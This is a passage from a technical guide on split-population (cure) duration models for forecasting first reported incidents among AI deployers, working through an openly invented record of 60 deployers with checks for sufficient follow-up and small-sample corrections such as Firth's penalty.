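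In the version documented in May 2024, the same code also returns the wrong hazard by default. The hazard of a deployer that may or may not be at risk is πf(t) / [(1 − π) + πS(t)]. At year five this is 0.021 a year, which is the 11% chance of being at risk multiplied by the rate of 0.19. The package returns this figure if the user asks for "hazard". Its default is "conditional hazard", which puts the 11% into the formula where the original 24.5% belongs. This counts the five quiet years twice and gives 0.009, less than half the correct value. The package manual, *Split-Population Duration (Cure) Regression* (Beger, Chiba and colleagues, 2024), lists the same default for the forecasting function. It is safer to ask for "hazard" or to work from the formulas above.

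### Two regressions

So far all 51 deployers without an incident have the same 11% chance of being at risk. To tell them apart, the model needs covariates, meaning measured characteristics of each deployer. These can enter in two places:

πᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zᵢγ)) and λᵢ = exp(−xᵢβ)

The first equation is a logistic regression, with covariates z and coefficients γ, for whether deployer i is at risk. The second is a regression, with covariates x and coefficients β, for how soon an at-risk deployer has its incident. Farewell proposed the logistic form in 1982, according to *Bayesian Semiparametric Mixture Cure (Frailty) Models* (2025). Medical papers call the two parts "incidence" and "latency", so "incidence" in a cure model does not mean the rate of new cases. A positive γ means that a higher value of the covariate makes a deployer more likely to be at risk, whereas a positive β means that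 a higher value makes the wait for an incident longer.

Political scientists have a useful rule for dividing up the covariates, based on the distinction between structural causes and triggers in Belkin and Schofer's 2003 study of coups. Weak civil institutions make a coup possible and a crisis determines when it happens, but a crisis in a country without the structural causes does not lead to a coup. In *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) applied this distinction to forecasts of coups, revolts and other unlawful changes of leader, using monthly data on up to 168 countries with only 45 events. Because national wealth and type of regime differ mostly between countries, Beger and colleagues found them better suited to separating countries at risk from the rest. Counts of protests vary mostly from month to month within a country, which makes them useful for timing.

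For AI deployers, the regression for being at risk would include stable facts, such as whether the system makes decisions about people and whether outsiders ever see its output. The timing regression would include changing facts, such as the number of users, a recent switch to a new model, or cuts to the staff who check the output. Some covariates, such as the number of users, could belong in both. More users bring an incident sooner, but journalists may never write about a system with very few users.

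A covariate can go into both regressions, and its coefficients may even point in opposite directions. Schneider (2019), in *Dealing with Heterogeneity in Discrete Survival Analysis using the Cure Model*, used the same four characteristics in both regressions for 432 released prisoners, whom an earlier project had followed for a year. Prisoners with work experience were somewhat more likely to belong to the group that could be rearrested, but within that group their chance of rearrest in any given week was lower. None of the coefficients, including these two, was statistically significant. To address this, Schneider adds a penalty that shrinks weak coefficients, often to exactly zero, which helps to determine from the data which regression a covariate belongs in.

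The equation for being at risk is usually harder to estimate than the equation for timing. In Beger and colleagues' log-logistic model of coups, two of the three timing covariates had clear effects. Other things equal, the expected time to a coup under a military regime was about a third as long as under other regimes. None of the seven covariates in the risk equation was significant at the usual 5% level. The coefficient for military regimes in that equation was 10.8, which multiplies the odds of being at risk by about 50,000, but its standard error was 9.3, so the true value could easily be zero. If a dataset with 290 coups is too small to estimate the risk equation precisely, nine incidents are too few for seven covariates and probably too few for two.

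### How software codes the censored deployers

A logistic regression normally has an observed outcome, such as whether a patient recovered, but the regression for being at risk has none for censored deployers. The spduration package requires one anyway, so its data-preparation function labels a spell, the stretch of time over which one unit is followed, "at risk" if it ended in the event and "not at risk" otherwise.

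The labels misclassify every unit that will have its event later. If a researcher had prepared the invented record just after year three, the package would have labelled 53 deployers as not at risk, but two of them had incidents within the next 16 months. Beger, Dorff and Ward, who follow Svolik's convention in using the label, acknowledge the problem. They knew of no alternative and thought it probably safe to assume that most censored spells were not at risk, since so few spells ended in an irregular change of leader.

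That may be reasonable for countries such as Canada and Germany, but it is much less so for deployers with five years of history. A model that took the labels as true would estimate, for the invented record, an at-risk share of exactly 9/60, or 0.15, and a rate of 9/19, or 0.47 a year. It would forecast that none of the remaining 51 deployers would ever have a first incident.

The likelihood above avoids this because it leaves open whether a censored deployer is at risk. Statisticians call a group with unobserved membership a latent class. *Dynamic Prediction in Mixture Cure Models* (2025) describes the usual way to fit a model with a latent class, the expectation-maximisation algorithm. It uses the current estimates to calculate each censored unit's chance of being at risk, re-estimates the model with those chances as weights, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

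In the invented record, the weights settle at 0.11, so each censored deployer counts as 0.11 of an at-risk deployer and the 51 together count as 5.7. The at-risk share is (9 + 5.7)/60, which is 0.245 again. The 5.7 waited five years each, or 28.5 years in all, so the rate is 9/(19 + 28.5), or 0.19. Taking the labels as true is the same as setting the weights to 0, and in the ordinary model they are all 1.

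The package's code suggests that spduration does use the latent-class likelihood, despite its labels. In *Split-population duration (cure) regression*, the main fitting function passes on the label in a table with the duration, the end-of-spell marker and the event itself. *Split-population Weibull regression* then fits an ordinary Weibull model to get starting values, and estimates both regressions at once by maximising a single likelihood. It never runs a separate logistic regression on the labels. In the last row of a spell, the label is 1 exactly when the event occurred, so the likelihood can use it to mark events without treating censored units as immune. This agrees with the published formula and with Beger and colleagues' remark that the fitting function accommodates censored spells.

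A user can check this, in spduration or any other package, by fitting a log-logistic split model without covariates to the invented record. An at-risk share of about 0.20 means the software treats censored deployers as a mixture, and 0.15 means it treats the labels as true.

Even if estimation is sound, the labels can distort how the model is evaluated. According to the manual, the package's plot of the predicted chances of being at risk compares them with the labels by default. A model that correctly gave a high chance to a deployer whose incident was still a year away would look wrong on that plot. The labels can also leak information into a test of forecasts, because the package assigns them based on how each spell ended. If the test period begins at year three, a researcher has to cut the data there before creating the labels. Otherwise, deployers 8 and 9 would be labelled as at risk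 in the training data because of incidents that had not happened yet.

### What "never" can mean

In the likelihood, "never at risk" means a hazard of exactly zero for all time. Few deployers can meet that standard, and any that plainly do should be left out of the data. Beger and colleagues give the example of men, whom a researcher would leave out of a study of age at first pregnancy. Similarly, a study of injuries caused by AI should drop firms whose only AI system filters spam, instead of using the model to estimate whether they are immune. The split is useful for deployers whose status is unclear.

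For those deployers, "never" can only mean that the risk is negligible over some period. Suppose the 45 or so deployers classified as never at risk under the exponential fit had a hazard of 0.001 a year. Together they would have about 0.2 incidents in five years, so the record would look the same as if their hazard were zero. A 0.5% chance in five years hardly matters to any one of these firms, but a regulator responsible for 20,000 of them would see about 20 first incidents a year from a group classified as never at risk.

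The meaning of the estimated never-at-risk share also depends on the length of follow-up. Discrimination by a hiring system may come to light only when a lawsuit forces the firm to hand over its records, perhaps eight years after deployment. A five-year study could not distinguish that firm from one that never had a problem. The estimated share therefore includes deployers with slow risks as well as those with none, and a forecast for year ten assumes that no deployer has a slow risk.

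A deployer can also change groups. A shop whose chatbot only gives opening hours may be effectively immune until it lets the chatbot issue refunds. Beger, Dorff and Ward face the same problem with countries, so they apply the split to each country in each month. Canada might not be at risk one year but might be the next, if a disaster changed its circumstances. Their model allows this because the covariates in its risk equation can change over time. But if those covariates change quickly, a deployer would move in and out of the "never" group from month to month, and "never" would lose its meaning. Beger and colleagues suggest using only slow-moving covariates in that equation.

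With only a handful of incidents, it is simpler to follow each system than each deployer's whole use of AI. If a shop gives its chatbot the power to issue refunds, the researcher ends the old system's record as censored and starts a new one at time zero. "Never at risk" then describes one system used in one way. It helps to set the threshold for "never at risk" before fitting the model, for example at less than a 1 in 100 chance of a first reported incident within ten years of deployment.

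## Checking whether the never-at-risk share can be estimated

For the invented record, the profile likelihood is nearly flat from an at-risk share of about a quarter up to one. Sixty deployers may be too few, in which case a larger study of the same length would be enough to estimate the share. Or five years may be too short, in which case adding deployers would help very little. The distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to add deployers or wait. For now, we assume that every incident reaches the public record.

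### Identifiable on paper

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind observed would determine it uniquely. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues separate two versions of this question for split-population models. One is purely mathematical. Suppose somebody knew the exact fraction of units without an event at every moment, forever. The model is identifiable in its mathematical form if only one combination of π and S(t) could produce that curve, so that

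(1 − π₁) + π₁S₁(t) = (1 − π₂) + π₂S₂(t) for all t ≥ 0

implies π₁ = π₂ and S₁ = S₂. Hanin and Huang (2014), in *Identifiability of cure models revisited*, worked out when this holds for broad classes of model. The common choices pass, including Weibull, log-logistic, gamma and log-normal waiting times. In all of them S(t) falls to zero, so the level at which the curve finally settles gives 1 − π, and the path down to that level gives S(t). Covariates need not spoil this. In their survey, Maller and colleagues cite Li, Taylor and Sy (2001), in *Identifiability of cure models*, for the result that once the waiting times have an assumed formula, the at-risk share can depend on covariates in any way at all.

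The phrase "for all t ≥ 0" matters because the invented record covers only five years, in which 15% of deployers had an incident. Perhaps 15% were at risk and all of them have had their incident, perhaps 30% were at risk and half have, or perhaps everyone was at risk and 15% have. If S(t) can take any shape, every at-risk share π from 0.15 to 1 fits the five years perfectly, with S(t) = 1 − F(t)/π, where F(t) is the fraction of all deployers with an incident by time t. Observing a million deployers for five years would not narrow that range.

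The exponential model avoids this ambiguity by assuming that at-risk deployers have a constant incident rate. That rate can be estimated from how quickly incidents thin out over five years, then used to predict how many are still to come. If the fitted values were the true ones, about 510 deployers with 77 incidents would be enough, on average, to put π = 1 outside the 95% interval. The current record is too small for that, even if waiting times are exponential. The record also can't be used to confirm that they are, particularly after year five, and the estimate of π depends on what happens then.

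### Immune or merely slow

The data can determine π while relying less on an assumed formula only if the longest possible follow-up reaches the latest time at which an at-risk unit could have its event. Statisticians call this condition sufficient follow-up. If it holds, the plateau of the Kaplan–Meier curve converges to the true never-at-risk share as the sample grows. Otherwise, the plateau is too high because it includes at-risk units whose events would have come later.

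At year five, the hiring system that a lawsuit exposes in year eight has the same row in the data as an immune invoice-sorting system. Both entered at 0 and left at 5.0 with no incident. No statistical method can tell such slow cases from immune ones using those rows alone.

Taken literally, the condition is too strict for most purposes. Exponential waiting times have no upper limit, so no study would be long enough. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, therefore call follow-up practically sufficient if an at-risk unit's chance of having its event after the study ends is below a small threshold, such as 1%. That chance is 39% under the exponential fit to the invented record.

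A model with covariates has stricter follow-up requirements. Musta, Patilea and Van Keilegom (2022), in *A 2-step estimation procedure for semiparametric mixture cure models*, list the conditions for a popular version that doesn't assume a particular shape for the waiting times. One condition is that, for almost every combination of covariates, some units stay under observation past the last possible event. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (2025) points out that follow-up can be long enough for the whole sample but too short for some groups within it. This could easily happen with AI incidents. A collision involving a driverless taxi is news the same day, while discrimination in hiring can take years to come out, so a curve that pools the two might go flat after the early collisions and before the first lawsuits.

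### The three-step check

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues recommend consulting expert knowledge of the subject, inspecting the shape of the Kaplan–Meier curve, and running formal tests before fitting a split-population model. Their example uses data on the 261 leukaemia patients described earlier, of whom 174 had an event.

Expert knowledge supports splitting leukaemia patients into those who are cured and those still at risk. About 22.6% of adults with this form of the disease survive five years, and doctors usually regard those survivors as cured, although late relapses happen. We have no comparable knowledge about AI deployers. Many will plausibly never have a reported incident, but nobody has watched enough of them for long enough to know how late a first incident can come.

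The signs to look for on the curve are fewer events per year towards the end and then a long flat stretch. Step height is misleading because each event moves the curve further when fewer units remain. The leukaemia curve is flat for its last 2.7 years. The curve for the invented record is flat for only 0.7 years, after the last incident at year 4.3. An equally long gap, from year 3.0 to year 3.7, ended with another incident.

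The older of the two sets of formal tests checks first whether there is any immune group and then whether follow-up is sufficient. For the leukaemia patients, the Kaplan–Meier curve implies that 67% would ever have an event, which is far enough below 100% to establish an immune group. The invented record fails the first test. In one version of that test, the statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the split and ordinary models. It is 0.45 here, and about 2.7 would be needed at the 5% level.

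Mudunkotuwa and colleagues use the q_n test to check for sufficient follow-up. It measures the flat stretch at the end of the curve and counts the events in a window of the same length ending at the last event. Many events followed by an equally long stretch without any suggest that no at-risk units remain. The window contains 19 events in the leukaemia data (day 699 to day 1,679) and two in the invented record (year 3.6 to year 4.3).

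Maller, Resnick and Shemehsavar (2021), in *Exact and Asymptotic Tests for Sufficient Followup in Censored Survival Data*, worked out how large the count should be. They leave out the last event itself, so the invented record scores one by their count. In a large sample with insufficient follow-up, the probability of a count of k is

(1/4) × (3/4)^k

At the 5% level this gives a limit of 9.41, so a study with fewer than ten events in the window cannot pass, whatever their dates.

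That limit assumes that censoring times are spread evenly up to the end of the study, as when patients join a trial at a steady pace. In the invented record, every censored deployer is censored at exactly year five. The more general formula in the survey by Maller and colleagues replaces the 1/4 with a number that depends on how the censoring times are spread. For a single common cut-off, that number approaches 1/2 and the limit drops to about 3.3, which nine incidents could exceed. A count of one still fails, because a count of at least one would occur half the time if follow-up were insufficient.

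A large sample does not guarantee a pass either. Maller, Resnick and Shemehsavar applied the test to 4,248 patients with one type of brain cancer, whose survival curve seemed to level off at 32%. The last death came at 435 months and follow-up ended at 503. Only three other deaths fell in the window, so even 42 years of follow-up were not enough to establish a cured group of that size. The result depends on a few late events, and one more can reverse it. Yuen and Musta also cite simulations in which the test wrongly classified follow-up as sufficient more often than its nominal error rate allows.

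### The RECeUS rule

A newer rule by Selukar and Othus, called RECeUS, combines the two questions. It begins by comparing split and ordinary models on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood. Lower is better. If an ordinary model wins, the procedure stops there. Otherwise it requires an estimated never-at-risk share above 0.025 and a ratio

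r = S(τ) / [(1 − π) + πS(τ)]

below 0.05, where τ is the longest follow-up in the data. The ratio compares the fraction of at-risk units still without an event to the fraction of all units still without one.

For the leukaemia patients, the best model is a Weibull split with a cured share of 0.32. It implies that 0.2% of the uncured are still without an event after 7.3 years, compared with 32.3% of all patients, a ratio of 0.006. In the invented record, 38.8% of at-risk deployers and 85% of all deployers are still without an event, a ratio of 0.46.

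| Check | Leukaemia trial | Invented record | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat stretch after last event | 2.7 years | 0.7 years | judgement |
| Events in the late window, including the last | 19 | 2 | at least 10 by the published limit |
| AIC of best ordinary model | 610.1 | 81.5 | higher than the split model's |
| AIC of best split model | 588.8 | 83.0 | lower than the ordinary model's |
| Never-at-risk share | 0.32 | 0.755 | above 0.025 |
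| RECeUS ratio | 0.006 | 0.46 | below 0.05 |

The invented record passes only the check on the size of the never-at-risk share, which is the number in doubt. The final fit to the leukaemia trial implies a ratio of 0.46 after about 16 months, when nobody would have tried to estimate a cure rate from the trial.

In real data, deployers start at different times, so the rule's use of the longest follow-up is a weakness. One early adopter with 15 years of history would set τ at 15, even if every other deployer had been followed for three years. It is safer to calculate the ratio at a time that a fair number of deployers have reached.

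### How many more years

With the fitted rate of 0.19 a year, the ratio falls below 0.05 after about 17 years. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026) offers two criteria for this kind of calculation. One requires the overall curve to come within some distance of its plateau, and the other requires that only a small fraction of at-risk units still be waiting. For the invented record, the curve comes within one percentage point of its plateau after 17 years, and 5% of at-risk deployers are still waiting after 16. The distance to the plateau is πS(t), so the two criteria are equivalent once the first tolerance is divided by π.

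These answers are only as reliable as the fitted rate. At the lower end of the profile interval, where 9% of deployers are at risk and their rate is 0.40, about eight years of follow-up would satisfy the RECeUS ratio. If half are at risk, it would take 50 years. If all are at risk, the ratio equals 1 at every age, so no amount of follow-up would be enough. The seventeen-year estimate therefore means only that follow-up would have to be a good deal longer than five years.

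Several years without a new incident would shorten the wait. If observation continued to year eight without another incident, the estimated at-risk share would fall to 0.16, the ratio would fall to 0.04, and the split model would have the lower AIC (85.7 against 89.5). The record would then pass the RECeUS rule with the same nine incidents. Under the current fit, the chance of three more years without an incident is about 8%, so it would be a mistake to plan on them, but it is worth rechecking each year.

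Silva-Resende and colleagues also propose a test that subtracts the fitted never-at-risk share from the final level of the Kaplan–Meier curve. A positive difference points to insufficient follow-up, and for the invented record the difference is 0.85 − 0.755, or about 0.10. However, the test's null hypothesis is that follow-up is sufficient, and nine incidents are unlikely to provide enough evidence to reject it. When the researcher is unsure, Yuen and Musta advise making insufficient follow-up the null hypothesis, because wrongly concluding that follow-up is sufficient does more harm than wrongly concluding that it is insufficient. Their advice seems clearly right for AI incidents.

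### Everyone at risk, at very different rates

A curve can also flatten when no deployer is immune. If some deployers have high incident rates and others very low ones, those with high rates have their incidents early and leave the group that has not yet had one. The remaining deployers mostly have low rates, so the group's hazard falls, just as it does when immune deployers become a larger share of the group.

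The mathematics is simple if the rates follow a gamma distribution. Give each deployer its own constant rate λ, and let the rates have mean μ and variance θμ², so that a larger θ means more variation. The density of λ is then proportional to

λ^(1/θ − 1) × exp(−λ/(θμ))

A deployer with rate λ has no incident by time t with probability exp(−λt). Averaging over all deployers means multiplying the density by exp(−λt) and integrating. The product is another gamma curve, with θμ replaced by θμ/(1 + θμt). Since the area under such a curve is proportional to its scale raised to the power 1/θ, the average is

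S(t) = (1 + θμt)^(−1/θ)

and the hazard is μ/(1 + θμt). As θ shrinks to zero, S(t) becomes the ordinary exponential curve. When θ is large, it drops quickly at first and then declines so slowly that it looks level. But it never stops declining, and it ends at zero.

This model, fitted to the invented record, gives a mean rate of 0.045 a year and a θ of about 3.8. Its log-likelihood is −39.56, compared with −39.52 for the split model, and both models have two parameters. The record is therefore about 5% more probable under the split model, which is no reason to prefer it. The table lists the expected number of the 60 deployers without an incident under each model.

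| Year | Observed | Split model | Varying rates | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 54 | 54 | 55 | 55 |
| 5 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| 10 | | 48 | 46 | 43 |
| 20 | | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| 50 | | 45 | 33 | 12 |

The three models' predictions agree over the period the data cover. They still differ little for the sixth year, when the chance of a first incident is 1.9% under the split model, 2.3% under the varying-rates model and 3.2% under the ordinary model. The main differences are in the long-run predictions and in how many deployers could be called safe. If "never" means less than a 1 in 100 chance of a reported incident in ten years, the threshold suggested earlier, the "never" group includes about 29% of deployers under the varying-rates model and 76% under the split model.

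More follow-up would do less to distinguish the split model from the varying-rates model than from the ordinary model. Even if no new incidents were recorded until year eight and the record passed the RECeUS rule, that record would be only 2.6 times as probable under the split model as under the varying-rates model. The formal checks test whether the at-risk group has run out, and their comparison models do not include one with gamma-distributed rates. Researchers should add one to the AIC comparison, which takes only a few lines of code.

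Both explanations could also be true. *The effect of frailty term in the standard mixture model* (Calsavara, Tomazella and Fogo, 2013) lets rates vary within the at-risk group of a split model. ("Frailty" means unobserved differences in risk.) This is probably the most realistic description of AI deployers, but it needs three parameters, and the invented record has barely enough data to estimate one.

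Knowledge from outside the record could show whether some systems are truly immune or whether rates of harm merely vary between systems. An engineering explanation of why a class of systems has no way to cause the harm in question would be much stronger evidence of immunity than any plateau. If engineers can only say that the harm is unlikely, it is more accurate to describe the systems as having varying rates.

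### When analysts did not wait

*Bias in Mean Survival From Fitting Cure Models With Limited Follow-Up* (Othus, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), the re-analysis of six cancer trials mentioned earlier, shows how fitting these models too early can affect their estimates. All six trials were in leukaemia. The early estimate of mean survival was higher than the later one in four trials, lower in one, and almost the same in the sixth. Early estimates would tend to be too high if patients who had not yet relapsed were treated as cured. But even if the early estimate were equally likely to be higher or lower than the later one, it would be higher in at least four of five trials nearly one time in five, so six trials are weak evidence for a consistent direction.

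In a simulation, the true values are known, so estimates can be checked against them. *The Extrapolation Performance of Survival Models for Data With a Cure Fraction* (Kearns, Stevenson and colleagues, 2021) simulated data from a Weibull split model in nine scenarios that varied in sample size and length of follow-up. With the shortest follow-up, none of the split models extrapolated well. They improved with longer follow-up, except one that wrongly assumed a log-normal distribution. A 2020 case study by Grant and colleagues, cited by Mudunkotuwa and colleagues, also found that estimates from early data can differ substantially from later ones.

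Kearns and colleagues also report a result favouring the split model. In their simulations, models without a cured group did markedly worse than those with one, and a split model could get the hazard right without estimating the cured share accurately. But the simulated patients included a cured group, so the comparison does not show how the models perform when there is none, and there may be none among AI deployers.

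How data are collected can matter as much as the length of follow-up. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a transplant study of 48 patients with up to 1.6 years of follow-up. The full data gave little visual support for a cured group, but the hospital had monitored patients actively for only the first year and relied on routine contact after that. When the researchers cut the data at one year, both the curve and the tests supported a split model. Discarding data made the study look more conclusive, which is a good reason to distrust both results.

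Something similar would happen if a regulator surveyed deployers every quarter for two years and then relied on news reports. The curve could change slope when the surveys stopped, even if the underlying risk stayed the same. Anyone with such a record should run the checks separately on the actively monitored years.

### Working with a short record

Some methods are meant to estimate the at-risk share even when follow-up is too short. One group uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to extend the curve past the end of the data. Maller and colleagues describe an estimator of this kind that Escobar-Bach and colleagues published in 2022. It compares the number of events in two successive periods of equal length at the end of follow-up and assumes that the counts will keep shrinking by the same proportion.

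The invented record has six incidents in the first half of its five years and three in the second. If the count keeps halving every two and a half years, the total will be 6 + 3 + 1.5 + …, or 12, and the at-risk share is 0.20. But the result depends heavily on the period chosen. Using only the last four years gives 0.17. No estimate can be made from only the last three, because each half contains two incidents and a series that does not shrink has no finite total. The estimator did well in its developers' simulations, but it needs many events near the end of follow-up, and an incident record this small has hardly any. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023) uses the same extrapolation to test whether follow-up was long enough, which it probably was if extending the curve changes the estimate very little.

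Other methods avoid the problem by assumption. Bremhorst and Lambert (2013), in *Flexible estimation in cure survival models using Bayesian P-splines*, let the data determine the shape of the waiting times but force the at-risk group's survival function to reach zero at the end of follow-up, which is reasonable after a long plateau. In the invented record, this constraint would classify all 51 remaining deployers as never at risk and give an at-risk share of 0.15, so it is worth checking whether a software package imposes it by default.

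Unlike the split-population model, Bremhorst and Lambert's model gives each patient a random number of cancerous cells, and the event happens when the first of them grows into a detectable tumour. Patients with no such cells are cured. For deployers, hidden flaws could take the place of the cells. Bremhorst and Lambert show that when follow-up is too short, researchers cannot determine the cured share, but they can determine how covariates affect the number of cells and the speed of growth, provided that no covariate is used for both. Researchers studying deployers might therefore learn that systems making decisions about people have twice as many flaws as others, without learning how many deployers have none.

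## Correcting for a small number of incidents

More years of follow-up would help separate immune deployers from slow ones but might not add many incidents. Under the exponential split fit, only about six of the 51 censored deployers are still at risk, so even a very long study would end with about 15 first incidents. Political scientists and medical statisticians have faced the same shortage of events in logistic regression, and some of their corrections also apply to split-population models.

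### Why more rows do not help

A common way to analyse duration data is to make a table with one row per unit per year and estimate the yearly chance of an event with logistic regression. In the invented record, the 51 censored deployers supply 255 rows and the other nine supply 23. Nine of these 278 rows contain an incident.

Without covariates, the regression estimates a single number, the intercept. This is the log-odds of an incident in a year, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the yearly probability. With n rows, its standard error is

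1 / √[n p (1 − p)]

When events are rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so n p (1 − p) is close to the number of events. The invented record has nine incidents in 278 yearly rows, and the standard error is 0.339. Using months instead of years gives 3,291 rows but lowers the standard error only to 0.334. Adding 60 more deployers that each went five years without an incident lowers it to 0.336. A tenth incident in the original 278 rows would lower it more, to 0.322.

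*Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (Allison, 2012) also attributes the problem to the small number of events rather than their rarity. A sample of 1,000 with 20 events is a problem, but a sample of 10,000 with 200 events may be fine, although events make up 2% of both.

Researchers studying rare events can save a lot of work by collecting only a sample of the non-events. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a dataset of 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, with the pair at war in only 1,042. They show that researchers could discard nearly 300,000 of the peaceful observations with little effect on the conclusions. They advise collecting every event and seldom more than two to five times as many non-events.

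A researcher who has to read each deployer's documents to find out what its system does could read only those of the nine deployers with incidents and 27 of the 51 censored ones, chosen at random. The standard error of a typical coefficient would rise by only about 6%. Incidents would make up 25% of this sample instead of 15%, so the researcher would need to subtract ln[(0.85/0.15) × (0.25/0.75)], or 0.64, from the intercept of a logistic regression for having an incident within five years. In a split-population model, the researcher could instead weight each sampled censored deployer by 51/27.

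### A small bias and a large uncertainty

With few events, the estimated log-odds are also too low on average. Suppose nine incidents is the long-run average for 278 rows. A record that happens to have six incidents gives log-odds that are 0.42 too low, while a record with 12 gives log-odds only 0.30 too high. These errors do not cancel out. King and Zeng approximate the resulting bias in the intercept as

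(p − 0.5) / [n p (1 − p)]

For rare events, the numerator of this fraction is close to −0.5, so the bias is roughly −1 divided by twice the number of events. The table compares the invented record with one with only two incidents in the same number of rows.

| | Nine incidents | Two incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of the log-odds | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| Standard error | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Yearly probability, uncorrected | 3.2% | 0.7% |
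| Yearly probability, log-odds corrected | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| 95% interval, uncorrected | 1.7% to 6.1% | 0.2% to 2.8% |

With nine incidents, the bias is about a sixth of the standard error. Correcting it moves the 95% interval from 1.7–6.1% to 1.8–6.4%, which hardly matters to anyone using the forecast. With two incidents, the bias is about a third of the standard error, so correcting it is more worthwhile, but the upper end of the interval is still sixteen times the lower end. No correction can narrow the interval much, because it is wide as a result of having only two events.

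King and Zeng have a second correction, for converting log-odds into probabilities. It averages the probability over the uncertainty in the coefficients, which raises the probability of rare events again. For the invented record, the two corrections together raise the yearly probability from 3.2% to 3.6%, so the model would predict ten incidents in a record that had nine. King and Zeng acknowledge that subtracting the second correction gives a nearly unbiased probability, but they recommend adding it because this reduced the average squared error in their simulations.

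Their simulations included a covariate, however, and a model without covariates is better left uncorrected. In such a model, the plain fraction 9/278 is already an unbiased estimate of the yearly probability. If the true probability is close to 3.2%, the plain fraction also has a slightly smaller squared error than the fully corrected figure.

The corrections matter more when the model includes a covariate. In simulations with 500 observations and about 14 events, King and Zeng compared the risk at a high and a low value of the covariate. Ordinary logistic regression and their preferred method gave estimates of the increase in risk that differed by an average of 128 percentage points, roughly a fifth of the true increase of about 600%.

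### When one covariate sorts every incident

A worse problem arises when one of the groups defined by a covariate has no events. Suppose 30 of the 60 deployers run systems open to the public, and all nine incidents happened at those 30. A logistic regression that predicts whether a deployer has an incident within five years then has no finite best estimate of the effect of public access. Any finite coefficient gives the other 30 deployers some chance of an incident, and a larger coefficient always fits better because it makes that chance smaller. Statisticians call this separation or, in duration models, monotone likelihood.

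Separation can easily happen by chance when a characteristic is uncommon. If only six of the 60 deployers use AI in hiring, there is a 36% chance that none of the nine incidents involves those six, even if hiring systems are as risky as the rest. The software would then report an enormous protective effect, usually with an even larger standard error.

The standard remedy is the Firth correction, which David Firth published in 1993. It adds a penalty to the log-likelihood ℓ(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters:

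ℓ*(θ) = ℓ(θ) + ½ log |I(θ)|

I(θ) is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the parameters, and |I(θ)| is its determinant. As a coefficient goes to infinity, the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1 and the information falls to zero. log |I(θ)| then falls without limit, so the penalised likelihood peaks at a finite value. Firth designed the penalty to remove the leading part of the small-sample bias, and the finite estimates are a useful side effect.

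In the simplest cases, Firth's penalty is the same as adding made-up data. For a model with only an intercept, it adds half an event and half a non-event, so nine incidents in 278 rows become 9.5 in 279. This raises the log-odds by 0.052, close to King and Zeng's 0.054. With two incidents, Firth's penalty adds 0.22 and King and Zeng's method adds 0.25. *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression*, a set of teaching notes, cites a study by Leitgöb that similarly found that King and Zeng's method overcorrects somewhat in samples under 200, while the penalised estimates seem unbiased.

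For a table of two groups by two outcomes, the penalty adds 0.5 to each cell. With nine incidents among 30 public systems and none among the other 30, the odds ratio becomes (9.5/21.5)/(0.5/30.5), or 27. The 95% interval from the penalised profile likelihood runs from about 3 to 3,500. The data therefore support the claim that public systems have at least about three times the odds of an incident, but they barely limit how much higher the odds could be.

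### What the correction does to forecasts

The made-up observations have an event rate of one half, so the Firth correction pulls predicted probabilities towards one half, which makes them too high for rare events. In the example of public and other systems, the fitted probabilities add up to 9.7 incidents, but there were nine. With only two incidents in the 278 yearly rows, the fitted total would be 2.5, which is 25% too high.

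Logistic regression has two repairs, FLIC and FLAC. FLIC keeps the corrected coefficients of the covariates but re-estimates the intercept by ordinary maximum likelihood, which makes the predicted number of events match the observed number. In the example, it lowers the five-year probability for a public system from 31% to 29%. FLAC adds a covariate that marks the made-up observations, so their high event rate no longer affects predictions for the real ones.

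Alam, Rahman and Bari (2022), in *On estimation for accelerated failure time models with small or rare event survival data*, adapted the first repair to ordinary duration models with Weibull, log-normal and log-logistic waiting times. They fit the model with the penalty, hold the covariate coefficients fixed, then re-estimate the intercept and scale without the penalty. In their simulations, with one continuous and one yes-or-no covariate, the penalised method had less bias and narrower confidence intervals than maximum likelihood. They recommend the method for samples of 50 or fewer, for rare events, and whenever there is separation.

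### Versions for split-population models

A split-population model has two regressions, and separation can occur in either. *Firth adjusted score function for monotone likelihood in the mixture cure fraction model* (Almeida, Colosimo and Mayrink, 2021) derives the Firth correction for this case, reports good results from simulations, and applies the method to data on Brazilian melanoma patients.

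Xu, Briollais and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Accommodating the Analysis Model in Multiple Imputation for the Weibull Mixture Cure Model*. They were studying 887 breast cancer patients, more than 85% of whom had no recurrence in up to 15 years. Their simulated datasets each had 1,000 patients, of whom either 25% or 10% had the event. The fuller of their two models included five covariates in both regressions. The Firth-type penalty consistently gave less biased estimates with smaller errors than maximum likelihood did, especially at the lower event rate.

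That lower rate still means about 100 events, 11 times as many as in the invented record. The simulations show that the penalty helps when events are fairly few, but they do not show how it performs with nine events. Xu has released an R package, Mixcure, that fits the penalised model and calculates profile-likelihood intervals, so a researcher could run the same kind of simulation for a record the size of their own.

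Xu and colleagues mainly studied how to handle missing covariates, which will be common in data on deployers. Dropping every patient with an undefined tumour type gave the most biased estimates for some types. Filling in the missing values several times, using a model that included the event and its timing, usually gave less biased estimates. In the invented record, dropping one of the nine deployers with an incident because nobody knows how many users it has would discard a ninth of the events.

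*A modified score function for monotone likelihood in promotion time cure rate models* (De Oliveira and Almeida, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of the correction's limits. It applies the correction to a related model, the kind Bremhorst and Lambert used, in which each patient has a random number of cancerous cells. The simulated samples had 50, 300, 600 or 1,000 people, but only six people in each sample had a certain characteristic. In one scenario, about 40% of the samples had monotone likelihood.

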